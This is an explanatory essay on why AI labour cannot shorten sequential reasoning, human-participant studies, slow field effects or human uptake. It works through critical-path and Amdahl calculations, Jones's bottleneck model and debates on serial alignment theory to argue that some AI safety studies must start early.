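# Research that AI labour cannot hurry: sequential work, human studies and human uptake, and which AI safety questions must start early

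## What AI speeds up in research and what it leaves alone

Researchers spend part of their time working, which includes reading, designing experiments, writing code and analysing results. They spend the rest waiting for a cell culture to grow, a volunteer to come back for a second visit or a committee to meet. AI systems have taken over a growing share of the work. AI labour (research work that AI systems do) is unusually easy to expand because a company can copy the worker. If it has enough computers, it can put ten thousand copies on a problem almost as easily as ten, but adding copies shortens the waiting much less than the work.

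The difference matters to AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm. Some of its questions need only thought and computing, but others need researchers to observe people for months or try out a rule in a real institution. AI labour cannot shorten the time these observations and trials have to run.

### The compressed century

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on what might go right with AI, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei coined the phrase "compressed 21st century" for research that fits many decades of ordinary progress into a few years. His main example is biology, his former field. He assumes an AI system that outdoes Nobel laureates in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. He guesses that such a system would produce the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years.

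Amodei estimates that perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, accounts for more than half of all progress in biology. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries also came late. Biologists had known of CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. More good minds might have seen this sooner. Most such discoveries don't depend on one another, so many teams could pursue them at once.

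Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, even though the first rate is at least as fast. He doubts the short window because experiments take a certain time, and scientists have to repeat and revise them a certain number of times to learn things they cannot deduce. If one round of an animal experiment takes three months, a year has room for four rounds and a decade for forty. A million AI scientists could run many experiments within each round, but they could not use the results of the fourth round to plan the second. Fitting a century of progress into one year would therefore require nearly everything to go right the first time.

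### What limits intelligence

Economists ask how much one more unit of labour or capital adds when everything else stays the same. For example, an air force that is short of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei proposes asking the same question about intelligence, and lists five things that can hold research back once intelligence is plentiful.

Several things limit how much AI can speed up research. One is the speed of the outside world. Cells grow at their own rate, so an experiment on them can take days or weeks whoever designs it. Another is a lack of data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator measurements to choose between them, and it is not clear that far cleverer physicists would do much better with the same measurements. Some systems are also intrinsically complex. The motion of three bodies under gravity is chaotic, so even a very powerful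 AI could predict it only a little further ahead than today's computers can. Humans impose constraints too, such as the legal requirements on clinical trials. Finally, physical laws set limits, such as the minimum energy a computation needs for every bit it erases.

Amodei treats only the physical laws on his list as absolute limits. He expects the others to constrain AI-assisted research at first, and expects ways around them to be found gradually. With enough AI help, researchers might eventually learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, build the bigger accelerator, or improve the system of clinical trials, though how far trials could shrink is disputed. These workarounds also take time, because someone has to build the accelerator or show that the cells behave like the animal. If that takes eight years, it won't help a study whose results people need in two.

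The research organisation Forethought made a broader forecast in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) of a century's worth of technological progress, across all fields, in under a decade. It expects mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology to advance fastest, while drug development and high-energy physics would lag because they depend on slow or expensive experiments. Forethought does not think these slower fields undermine the overall forecast, for two main reasons. First, the forecast is about average progress, so it could hold even if medicine did not advance at all, provided other fields advanced enough. Second, research labour would be so abundant that it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human work to designing the best possible experiments and analysing the results.

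Both points seem right about technology as a whole, but the first gives little help to anyone who needs one particular answer. If a health ministry wants to know whether a treatment is safe after five years, new theorems are no substitute for that answer. The second helps more, because one well-designed experiment can replace three poor ones, but somebody still has to run it from beginning to end.

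### How much research AI does in late 2026

Amodei was writing about a hypothetical system. Real AI systems already do a good deal of research, but unevenly. Some of the most detailed figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a November report on how the company's researchers use its agents, AI systems that carry out many-step tasks on a computer. Between March and October, the estimated share of delegated tasks that the agents completed without human intervention rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

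The agents' success rate depended heavily on the task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between August and mid-October, they succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI also cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so part of the rise since March may come from people choosing more suitable tasks.

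Anthropic instead measures the share of its AI research and development that its model, Claude, leads. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad instruction under human supervision. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The index relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

These are shares of work, and they do not translate directly into faster progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the pace of progress in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which it had unusual access to the company. It found that Anthropic's models were improving at about 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. Outsiders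 cannot fully check that judgement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

To produce a doubling like that, researchers must be working perhaps ten times faster, according to Ajeya Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, though she calls the number very uncertain. Researchers need computing power as well as time to test their ideas, and each new improvement is harder to find than the last, so much of the extra labour only keeps progress at its previous pace. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) described a related effect, in which the tasks that are hardest to automate take up more of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck as automation spreads.

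All this is in a field that suits AI labour well, because experiments on AI models mostly run on computers and don't involve waiting for patients to recover. Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day that passes outside. If those researchers ran a six-month study on human volunteers, the volunteers would be living outside the bubble, and the study would seem to the researchers to last five years.

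### Four sources of delay

Four things keep research slow even when labour is plentiful. They often occur in the same project, but they need separate treatment because a change that shortens one delay may not shorten another.

Sequential reasoning takes time because each step needs the result of the one before. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day, according to The Rundown AI, it withdrew three manuscripts after a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. Mathematicians can write dependent papers at the same time as the first one by assuming the first is correct, but then a mistake in it undermines them all. Serial time is the calendar time that sequential steps take regardless of the number of workers. A faster model shortens it, but more copies of the same model may not. How much research is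 sequential in this way is an open question.

Studies with human participants involve a different kind of delay. A government might want to know whether an AI model helps beginners carry out laboratory work that they could not otherwise manage. To find out, researchers would run an uplift study, in which they give some beginners access to the model, withhold it from others and compare how the two groups do. An AI system might draft the plan in an afternoon and analyse the results in another, but the researchers would still have to recruit the beginners and wait for them to come in and do the work by hand at a beginner's pace.

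Slow effects in the field are harder to speed up, because the wait does not depend on people's schedules. Ageing takes decades, as Amodei notes, and the full effects of a drug against it would also take decades to appear. Recruiting more people makes a study more precise but does not shorten the latency, which is the gap between an exposure and its effect. Following ten thousand patients for one year cannot show what happens to any of them in year twenty. The same limit would apply to a study of whether years of relying on an AI adviser weaken people's own judgement. Amodei hopes that better measures of ageing in the body will give researchers an earlier signal. For AI advisers, someone would first have to find such a signal and show that it predicts the later harm.

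Uptake also takes time, because people need to notice a result, check it, understand it, accept it and act on it. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 shows this delay outside research. President Kennedy's advisers had photographs of the Soviet missile sites at the start, and spent most of the following days working out what to do about them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the crisis would have lasted 31 hours at ten times the pace. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that the Americans would have taken a quite different and far riskier course if they had had only twenty-four hours to decide. Forethought thinks AI advisers might significantly help people decide faster, but still expects the speed of human brains and the schedules of institutions to hold decisions back.

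### Leaving questions for later

Deferral, which its advocates also call punting, means leaving a question for later researchers who will have better AI help. If AI labour keeps getting better and cheaper, this seems sensible for any question that can wait. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on tasks of two to four hours in seven months, and Forethought estimated in 2025 that the cost of running a model at a given level of ability was falling about tenfold a year. A problem of pure analysis that takes a team all of this winter may take next winter's models one night.

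The case for waiting for better AI weakens as more of a project's time goes to things AI can't speed up. For example, a regulator might have two years to decide whether schools may use a new kind of AI tutor, and the study it needs might have to follow pupils for eighteen months. If the regulator needs three months to absorb the findings, the study has to begin within three months. If the researchers instead wait a year for AI that cuts their planning and analysis from months to a day, they still have to follow the pupils for eighteen months. The results would arrive half a year after the decision, so the regulator would have to decide without them.

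Faster technology can make this worse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares speeding up technological progress to slowing down everything that does not speed up with it. In a decade with a century's worth of progress, the eighteen-month study would span fifteen years of technical change at the old rate. People would have to make decisions sooner, and the tutor in the study might be obsolete before the pupils finished. For reasons like these, Forethought argues that people cannot leave every hard problem to future AI. It expects some problems to arrive before there is an AI that people should trust with them, and it says some remedies work only if people start early.

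However, part of a project can start now while the rest waits. Forethought expects AI researchers to learn a good deal by reanalysing existing data with far more effort than anyone could spend on it before, but they can do that only if someone has collected the data. A team short of money today could recruit its participants and record what happens to them, and leave most of the analysis for later.

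## How to calculate the shortest time a study can take

Anyone who wants to start part of a study now and leave the rest to later AI needs to know how much time the AI could save. Project planners calculate how long a project will take by finding its critical path, the longest chain of steps in which each step has to wait for the one before. For research, the same method gives a study's time floor, the shortest calendar time the study could take if every step that AI can perform took no time.

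### Finding the critical path

The planner lists the steps and records for each one which other steps have to finish first, how long it takes and whether AI can do it. A step can finish no earlier than its own duration plus the finishing time of the last step it waits for. Working through the steps in order gives the shortest time the whole study can take. The planner then finds the critical path by starting at the step that finishes last and repeatedly moving back to whichever step it had to wait for longest.

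A hypothetical trial tests whether people who rely on an AI adviser for sixteen weeks get worse at noticing its mistakes. Its durations are made up for illustration.

| Step | Waits for | Can AI do it? | Weeks now | AI steps ten times faster | AI steps instant | AI steps ten times faster, ethics review and recruitment halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | nothing | yes | 8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
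| Ethics review | design | no | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Recruitment | ethics review | no | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Exposure and follow-up | recruitment | no | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Analysis | follow-up | yes | 6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Writing and review | analysis | yes | 6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Total | | | 52 | 34 | 32 | 26 |

Each of the six steps must finish before the next can start, so the critical path contains all of them and the trial lasts 52 weeks. AI can do 20 weeks of the work. If it works ten times faster than people, those 20 weeks become two and the trial lasts 34 weeks. If it works instantly, the trial still lasts 32 weeks, which is its time floor.

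Deciding which steps AI can do takes some care. An AI system could read the trial's plan and comment on it overnight, but if the rules require a human committee to approve it, ethics review still takes as long as the committee does. The table also assumes that AI can remove all six weeks of writing and review. If human referees account for four of those weeks, AI can remove only the other two, and the floor rises to 36 weeks.

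Some steps overlap without shortening the study. The first volunteer in this trial could start using the adviser in the first week of recruitment, but the last joins at the end of the tenth week and still needs the full sixteen weeks. The critical path therefore runs through the last person to join.

When some steps run in parallel, the planner has to set every AI step to zero before looking for the longest chain. Suppose the team also has to build the adviser, which takes human programmers 20 weeks and can be done during ethics review and recruitment. Those two steps take 16 weeks together, so the trial now has to wait for the software and lasts 56 weeks. If AI cuts the software work to zero, the trial has to wait for ethics review and recruitment again, and the floor is still 32 weeks. Subtracting the 40 weeks that AI could do from the 56-week critical path would give a floor of 16 weeks,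 which is too low because that path leaves out ethics review and recruitment.

### Amdahl's law

When the steps form a single chain, a short formula does the same job. It comes from computer design, where Amdahl's law gives the speed-up of a program when only part of it runs faster:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the original time that AI can accelerate, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If the original duration is 1, the part that AI cannot accelerate still takes 1 − f, and the rest takes f/s instead of f. The new duration is therefore (1 − f) + f/s, and the speed-up is 1 divided by that sum.

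In the invented trial, f is 20/52, or about 0.385. With s at 10, the new duration is 0.615 + 0.038, or about 0.654 of the old one, so the trial runs 1.53 times as fast and takes 34 weeks. As s grows, f/s shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches its upper limit of 1/(1 − f), which is 1.625 here. The value of s depends partly on how well many AI copies can divide up a piece of thinking.

In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, the engineer Karthik Duraisamy applies Amdahl's law to whole fields. He guesses that AI could speed up perhaps 90% of what holds back pure mathematics, which would make progress at most ten times faster. For commercial aviation he guesses 30%, which limits the speedup to about 1.4 times, because manufacturers would still have to build prototypes, run thousands of hours of physical tests and convince regulators. He calls the analysis simplistic, since a capable enough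 AI might find ways around the physical steps and so change these percentages.

That can happen in a single study too. A better design might need fewer volunteers and cut recruitment from ten weeks to six. The formula doesn't include this saving because it treats recruitment time as unaffected by AI, so the planner has to enter the new recruitment time and recalculate.

Better design can also avoid the need to run a study twice. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025), in *AI in Science*, describe research as a series of stages from choosing a question to testing an answer, but note that real projects often backtrack. If the volunteers in the invented trial misunderstood their instructions, the team might have to repeat everything, which would raise the floor to 64 weeks. If one trial in four needs a single repeat, the average floor is 40 weeks. An AI system that halved the number of repeats would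 cut the average to 36 weeks, saving twice as much time as going from tenfold speed to infinite speed.

### Faster AI or shorter queues

In the invented trial, a tenfold speed-up from AI saves 18 weeks, and any further speed-up can save at most two more. Halving the time for ethics review and recruitment saves eight weeks, so the trial then takes 26 weeks with AI that works ten times faster and 24 weeks with instant AI.

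Which change helps more depends on how fast the AI already is. A team with no AI should adopt it first, because that saves 18 weeks, while halving the administrative delay saves eight. Once AI does its steps more than 2.5 times faster than people, less than eight weeks of AI work remain, so halving the delay saves more time than even a perfect AI could. Such a team would do better to ask the ethics committee to meet more often, or to pay for a second recruitment site, than to wait for the next model.

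These savings run out as well. Benjamin Jones (2026), in *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the San Francisco Federal Reserve, described how fixing one bottleneck turns something else into the bottleneck. The sixteen-week follow-up takes up 31% of the original 52-week trial and 62% of the 26-week version. Recruiters and committees can do little more to shorten the 26-week trial. To make it much shorter, the team would need a way to learn the answer without watching people for that long.

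### Jones's model of a research field

A funder who pays for hundreds of studies, rather than scheduling just one, can move money between tasks as AI makes some of them cheaper. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) models how much faster a field could then advance. The result depends on the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive AI is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks hold back overall progress.

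The model treats research as a large set of tasks. The output of task j is r(j), and progress on some outcome Z, such as survival from a type of cancer, depends on an average of all the outputs:

rate of progress = ζ × Z^φ × [average of r(j)^θ]^(1/θ)

The constant ζ sets the scale. The exponent φ describes whether progress gets easier or harder as the field advances. θ (theta) sets the strength of the bottlenecks by determining which kind of average is used to combine the tasks' outputs. At θ = 1 it is the ordinary average, in which a very strong task makes up for a weak one. At θ = −1 it is the harmonic average, which stays close to the weakest values. If half the tasks have an output of one and the other half have infinite output, the ordinary average is infinite and the harmonic average is two. As θ falls towards minus infinity, the average approaches the output of the weakest task. Jones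 assumes θ is below zero.

In Jones's model, people can do every task and are equally productive at each. Machines, which include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI, can do only some tasks, and their productivity varies. A laboratory uses a machine for a task only when the machine produces more per dollar than a person would. It then divides a fixed budget among the tasks to make progress as fast as possible.

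At θ = −1, the laboratory does best by spending on each task in proportion to the square root of its unit cost, which is the price of one unit of the task's output. If T is the sum of these square roots over all tasks, progress per dollar is proportional to 1/T². Each group of tasks therefore makes up the same share of T as of the budget. In US and OECD statistics, labour accounts for about two thirds of research spending, so Jones assigns the remaining third to machines.

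If machines become infinitely productive at everything they now do, their unit costs fall to zero and their third of T disappears. T falls to 2/3 of its old value, so progress speeds up by a factor of 1/(2/3)², or 2.25.

Much of the machine budget goes to buildings, materials and instruments that AI cannot replace. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, and both halves start out equally productive, then infinitely good AI reduces T by a sixth. The gain is 1/(5/6)², or 1.44.

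Larger gains require machines to take over human work. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at all their present tasks and also at 25% of the human ones. The remaining human tasks make up three quarters of two thirds of T, which is half of T, so progress speeds up by a factor of 2², or 4. If machines take over 90% of the human tasks, one fifteenth of T remains and progress speeds up by a factor of 15², or 225.

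These four numbers are limits. For finite improvements and other values of θ, Jones derives a general formula:

gain = [ρ(1 − x) + λ^(−b) × x × (1 − ρ(1 − γ))/γ]^(−1/b), with b = θ/(θ − 1)

Here x is the machines' initial share of spending, and γ is their initial share of tasks. λ is the factor by which machine productivity rises, and ρ is the fraction of their current tasks that people keep. With θ = −1, x at one third and no new automation, a tenfold rise in machine productivity speeds up progress by a factor of 1.68, and a hundredfold rise by a factor of 2.04. The first increases in productivity bring most of the possible gain, as under Amdahl's law.

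The formula also covers automation by machines that do not improve. If machines initially do half the tasks and account for a third of the spending, then take over the remaining tasks with the same average productivity as before, the gain is again 2.25. If the machines were initially only just worth their cost, there is no gain.

Jones uses the model to work out what a tenfold acceleration would require. At θ = −1, AI would have to take over about half of the tasks that people now do, however well it did them. If people kept 40% of their tasks, machine productivity would have to rise about a hundredfold, and if they kept 20%, about tenfold. Amodei's millions of fast AI scientists would therefore not achieve a tenfold acceleration in any field where more than half of the human work has to happen away from a computer. Like Forethought, Jones expects mathematics to gain far more than drug development.

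To apply the model to a field, researchers have to measure the share of the field's tasks that AI can do. Jones suggests using tests such as PaperBench, which asks AI systems to replicate 20 machine-learning papers and divides the work into 8,316 separately graded tasks. The best system he cites, from 2025, could do 21% of them. That figure is out of date, but researchers could repeat the test with newer systems or build similar tests for other fields.

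### Progress per dollar and the length of one study

The 2.25 in Jones's model is the product of two gains of 1.5 each. If the laboratory keeps its spending on human tasks unchanged, making the machine tasks infinitely productive raises the harmonic average by a factor of 1/(1 − 1/3) = 1.5, which is Amdahl's law with f = 1/3. The laboratory also no longer needs to spend anything on the machine tasks, so it moves that third of its budget to the human tasks, which then receive 1.5 times as much money and produce 1.5 times as much.

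A single study gets the speedup that Amdahl's law predicts, but only part of the gain from reallocating the savings. The team running the invented trial could spend its savings on more recruiters and perhaps fill its places sooner, but the volunteers would still need sixteen weeks of exposure. A funder with many such trials could use the savings to run more of them. It might then learn more than twice as much each year for the same money, but each trial would still take at least 32 weeks.

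Jones's model also doesn't put tasks in order, so analysis never has to wait for follow-up, and a task that takes a small share of the budget has little effect on the result. In practice, such a task can cause a long delay. An ethics review might cost almost nothing but hold up the invented trial for six weeks. To estimate how long a study will take, the planner needs each step's share of the time, and its share of the budget is a poor guide to that.

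The model's gains are also initial gains, calculated by comparing the rate of progress just before and just after AI improves, with the state of the field held fixed. As the field advances, φ also affects that rate. Jones cites evidence that each further percentage gain gets harder to achieve in economic growth and in computer chips, so he expects a burst of AI ability to raise growth more at first than in the long run.

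### How strong the bottlenecks are

Jones's limits depend heavily on θ. The table applies his formula to the same four cases with other values.

| θ | Machines infinitely productive at all their present tasks | At only half of them | At all of them and 25% of human tasks | At all of them and 90% of human tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 8 | 3,375 |
| −1 | 2.25 | 1.44 | 4 | 225 |
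| −2.33 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 48 |
| minus infinity | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2 | 15 |

The choice of θ changes the answer by a factor of about two while people keep all their tasks, but by a factor of more than 200 once AI has taken over 90% of them. Forecasts of very fast progress therefore depend much more on θ than forecasts of modest progress do. Agrawal and colleagues instead multiply the productivity of the research stages together, so doubling the productivity of any stage doubles the total, and the gains have no ceiling.

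The most direct evidence on θ in research comes from earlier work by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor, who estimated how team members' abilities combined to produce results in hundreds of scientific and technological fields. Jones reports that θ was below zero in every field and about −1 in the typical one. This supports his choice of −1, but the study covered only human teams, and a very capable machine might combine with a research team differently.

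Jones also draws on his own experience, writing that inverting the matrix for one large statistical analysis would take him a lifetime by hand but takes his computer a minute. Progress in understanding the economy has not sped up nearly as much, which suggests that other tasks hold it back. He admits in his talk that progress in economics is hard to measure. Economic questions may also have become harder over the same period, in which case computers could have helped a great deal without visibly speeding up progress.

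Figures for the whole economy suggest somewhat stronger bottlenecks. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones (a different economist from Benjamin Jones) and Christopher Tonetti assume a θ of about −2.3. They use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how readily producers replace one input with another when relative prices change. Since σ equals 1/(1 − θ), their σ of 0.3 corresponds to a θ of −2.3, and Benjamin Jones's θ of −1 corresponds to a σ of 0.5. Each input needs the others when σ is below 1, but plenty of one can make up for a shortage of another when σ is above 1.

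Jones and Tonetti base their value of σ between tasks on estimates of how easily machines replace workers, which mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7. They argue that σ must be lower than these estimates, because the estimates also include the effect of machines taking over new tasks. They also note that computers' share of income in US private business has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000, even though computing power has grown enormously. We would expect this if cheap computing could not substitute for other inputs. But most of this evidence concerns the production of ordinary goods and services, and research may work differently.

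The question has drawn the most attention in AI research, because a low σ there would limit how far AI could speed up its own development. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how well researchers' labour can replace computing power, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. Counted this way, σ is 2.58, which means that labour and computing replace each other easily.

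But the companies' best models also grew, and researchers often need to test an idea at close to full size. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the estimate using the number of near-full-size experiments that a company could afford. The price of such an experiment had risen faster than salaries. The new estimate of σ was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but not statistically different from zero. At zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments. The two estimates fall on opposite sides of the key threshold, σ = 1, and both rest on only 27 yearly observations. For lack of better data, Whitfill and Wu also assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training.

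More recent work has not settled the matter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that σ is between 0 and 1 for AI research tasks but does not estimate it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists ways researchers might get around a shortage of computing, such as learning more from small experiments or finding improvements that need no experiments. Each would make labour a better substitute for computing than past data suggest.

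In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors, including Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 estimates inconclusive. They propose that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing and compare what the teams achieve. Because this would be expensive, they suggest using AI labour instead of human labour. Their cheapest option is to survey research managers on how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing, and with both.

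## Whether thinking itself has to happen in sequence

The calculations above assume that AI can cut the time for design and analysis to almost nothing, either because many copies can share the thinking or because one copy can do it much faster than a person. Some researchers doubt this for the hardest theoretical work, where someone may have to think about one idea for years before they can see the next. If they are right, such work has to start early even though it needs no volunteers or laboratory.

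### Soares's toy model

Nate Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. In 2022 he replied to researchers who defended their work on making AI more capable on the grounds that it helped alignment even more. He thought they were overlooking serial time.

Soares imagined that alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. (He thinks 1,800 people over ten years is more realistic, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time.) The other 100 person-years consist of four pieces that each take 25 years of unbroken work. Four people could work on these at the same time, but adding more people wouldn't speed them up, so the project would take at least 25 years.

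If artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most tasks, is 26 years away, the researchers finish with a year to spare. If capabilities work brings it two years closer, they have only 24 years and complete none of the four long pieces. They fail even if the same capabilities work also completes all 900 of the other person-years of work.

Soares made up these numbers, but he does believe that alignment contains long pieces of this kind. He models them on Einstein's work on general relativity and Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, in which one person spent years alone reworking the basic concepts. He also thinks that fields often grow up around slightly wrong concepts that their founders cannot see past, so progress has to wait for students who have learned the technical tools but are young enough to look at the problem afresh. A field that needs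 three such rounds will not get through them in five years, however many people join it.

He had also noticed that leading alignment researchers did not "stack", meaning that four times as many of them would not finish in a quarter of the time. Each newcomer with a strong intuition started working in a new direction. Assistants might double a leader's speed, but adding another leader barely increased it. If every direction took 30 years to pay off, a hundred leaders would still need 30 years. In practice some directions take less time than others, so having more leaders improves the odds that one of them is working on a shorter one.

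Several people who replied to Soares doubted that alignment needs a finished theory. One proposed that rough practical methods might be good enough for present systems, which developers could then use to help align slightly stronger ones, as long as the methods stayed ahead of each new system. Another thought that much alignment theory was confused because theorists had no real systems to examine, in which case experiments might shorten the theoretical work. A third noted that Soares's examples came from mathematics and theoretical physics, which are unusually sequential, while wartime engineering shows how much a large workforce can speed up a project. A defender of Soares answered that engineers can work in parallel only once somebody knows what to build, and that alignment had not reached that stage.

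These replies make it less likely that everything depends on a few long pieces of work. They do not explain how to divide such a piece if one exists, and *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, a 2023 request for ideas, treats that as an open problem.

### Faster thought and outside events

Soares measured his long pieces in years of human thought. An AI system that did the same thinking 50 times faster would finish a 25-year piece in six months, but 50 copies running at human speed would still take 25 years.

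The six-month figure holds only if the whole piece is thinking. If two of the 25 years go to waiting for something external, such as a long experiment, the piece takes nearly two and a half years at that speed, and no amount of faster thinking can bring it below two. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), a paper on when a crash programme to build AGI would become feasible, notes that investment does little for sub-problems that researchers must solve in a fixed order, and that any sub-problem that needs lengthy training in the physical world limits the speed of the whole project.

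The wait for a new generation of researchers is harder to classify. For people it is an outside event, since nobody can raise a student faster. AI companies release new models every few months, and a new model might be less committed to existing ideas about a problem than its predecessor. But it would have learned the same concepts from the same papers.

### The slow corporations

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a thought experiment from 2025, compares the value of faster thinking with the value of more thinkers. It describes three hypothetical AI companies with the same total computing, measured in years of use of Nvidia's H100 chip.

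| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | the median at leading AI companies | what a leading company could hire in a few years | all as good as the world's best 100 |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

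NormalCorp resembles a future AI company with human staff. AutomatedCorp represents a company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they fit 50 years of thinking into one calendar year. SlowCorp is NormalCorp with one-fiftieth of the serial time and one-fifth of the workforce.

Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve very little in its week. The thought experiment's guess is that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's progress in a tenth of a year or less. AutomatedCorp differs from NormalCorp by a similar amount in the other direction, so anyone who accepts that guess should expect AutomatedCorp to progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp. The best guess given is 20 times as fast.

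The upward jump multiplies the workforce by 50, while the downward one divides it by only five, because large teams waste more effort. Economists often describe this waste with an exponent α, where multiplying the workforce by k achieves as much as multiplying everyone's speed by k^α. With α at 0.7 for the downward jump and 0.3 for the upward one, 5^0.7 and 50^0.3 are both a little over three, so the two jumps are equivalent to about the same change in speed.

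In the discussion below the post, somebody objected that large projects are hard to divide and manage, and that a thousand AI research groups might produce the same 20 insights 50 times over. The reply was that AutomatedCorp's researchers are faster as well as more numerous. With α, the exponent on staff numbers, at 0.4, having 50 times the staff speeds up research nearly fivefold, while making each researcher 50 times faster speeds it up fiftyfold. That value of α came from studies of software engineering and was described in the reply as about the harshest in use. At that value, a company would need almost 18,000 times as many people to match a fiftyfold gain in speed. For forecasts of how AI will affect sequential theory, how fast one copy thinks therefore matters more than how many copies there are.

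The comparison has a weakness. Readers have to ignore that a week is too short to train a large model, however many chips a company owns. One commenter could not, and attributed most of their sense that SlowCorp would fail to this limit. Another pointed out that current methods suit the current mix of people and chips. A company with SlowCorp's resources would do much better in a world where everyone had always worked that way, so placing it in our world exaggerates its disadvantage.

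More thinking may also add little when researchers are short of experiments. The thought experiment gives this concern little weight because computing for AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in about twelve years and remained useful. A critic replied that the number of near-full-size experiments did not grow in the same way. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates conflict over the same point, which intuitions about imaginary companies cannot settle.

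### Trammell's limit on parallel work

Economic models of research usually allow for some waste in large teams, but they set no limit on how fast progress can become if enough researchers join. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. If every engineer alive joined a robot factory this morning, the factory would not be twice as productive ten minutes later, because people have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

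Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, therefore adds a second ingredient, which he calls parallelization technology. It covers whatever helps researchers divide a problem, work on the parts at once and put the results together. An accurate simulator of the factory would count, since engineers could test many changes in it at the same time, and so would software that coordinates a team of AI agents. The research effort that actually counts is whichever is smaller:

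effective research = min(research inputs, what parallelization technology can absorb)

Trammell thinks researchers were usually the scarcer of the two in the past. That would explain why economists could leave the other out. It also means the historical record provides little evidence about where the ceiling is, because research rarely reached it.

Automated research could reach it quickly. Better AI software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers improve the software again. The outcome then depends on how fast parallelization technology improves. If it keeps up with the number of researchers, progress accelerates as the usual models predict. If it improves more slowly than the number of researchers grows, but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates, but later. If it improves just enough to support ordinary exponential growth,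 automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it.

Coordination is one of two things that set the ceiling in AI research. A million AI researchers are useful only if they avoid repeating each other's work and can learn from each other's results. They have an advantage over people here because a new copy can start with everything an existing copy knows. In Soares's terms, copies should stack well, because they share the intuition that human research leaders find hard to pass on, but they also share its blind spots. Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have developed quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. If solving a problem depends on many people trying different routes until someone finds a short one, a thousand identical copies may amount to one attempt. Trammell expects developers to make AI teams more varied eventually.

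The other limit is the serial depth of experiments. Training a model consists partly of calculations that need the results of earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments side by side, but only better technology, such as faster chips, makes each one shorter. A company can't avoid the sequence by trying every possible model at once, because even if each of a model's ten trillion parameters could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of ten trillion possible models. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* concludes that when AI systems improve their successors, the fastest phase of growth probably ends when developers can no longer shorten the time from one generation to the next.

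Trammell has no estimate of how fast parallelization technology improves. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined task, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and seeing how far each group gets in a fixed time. Until someone runs this experiment, his model shows that a slowdown is possible but gives no reason to think it is likely.

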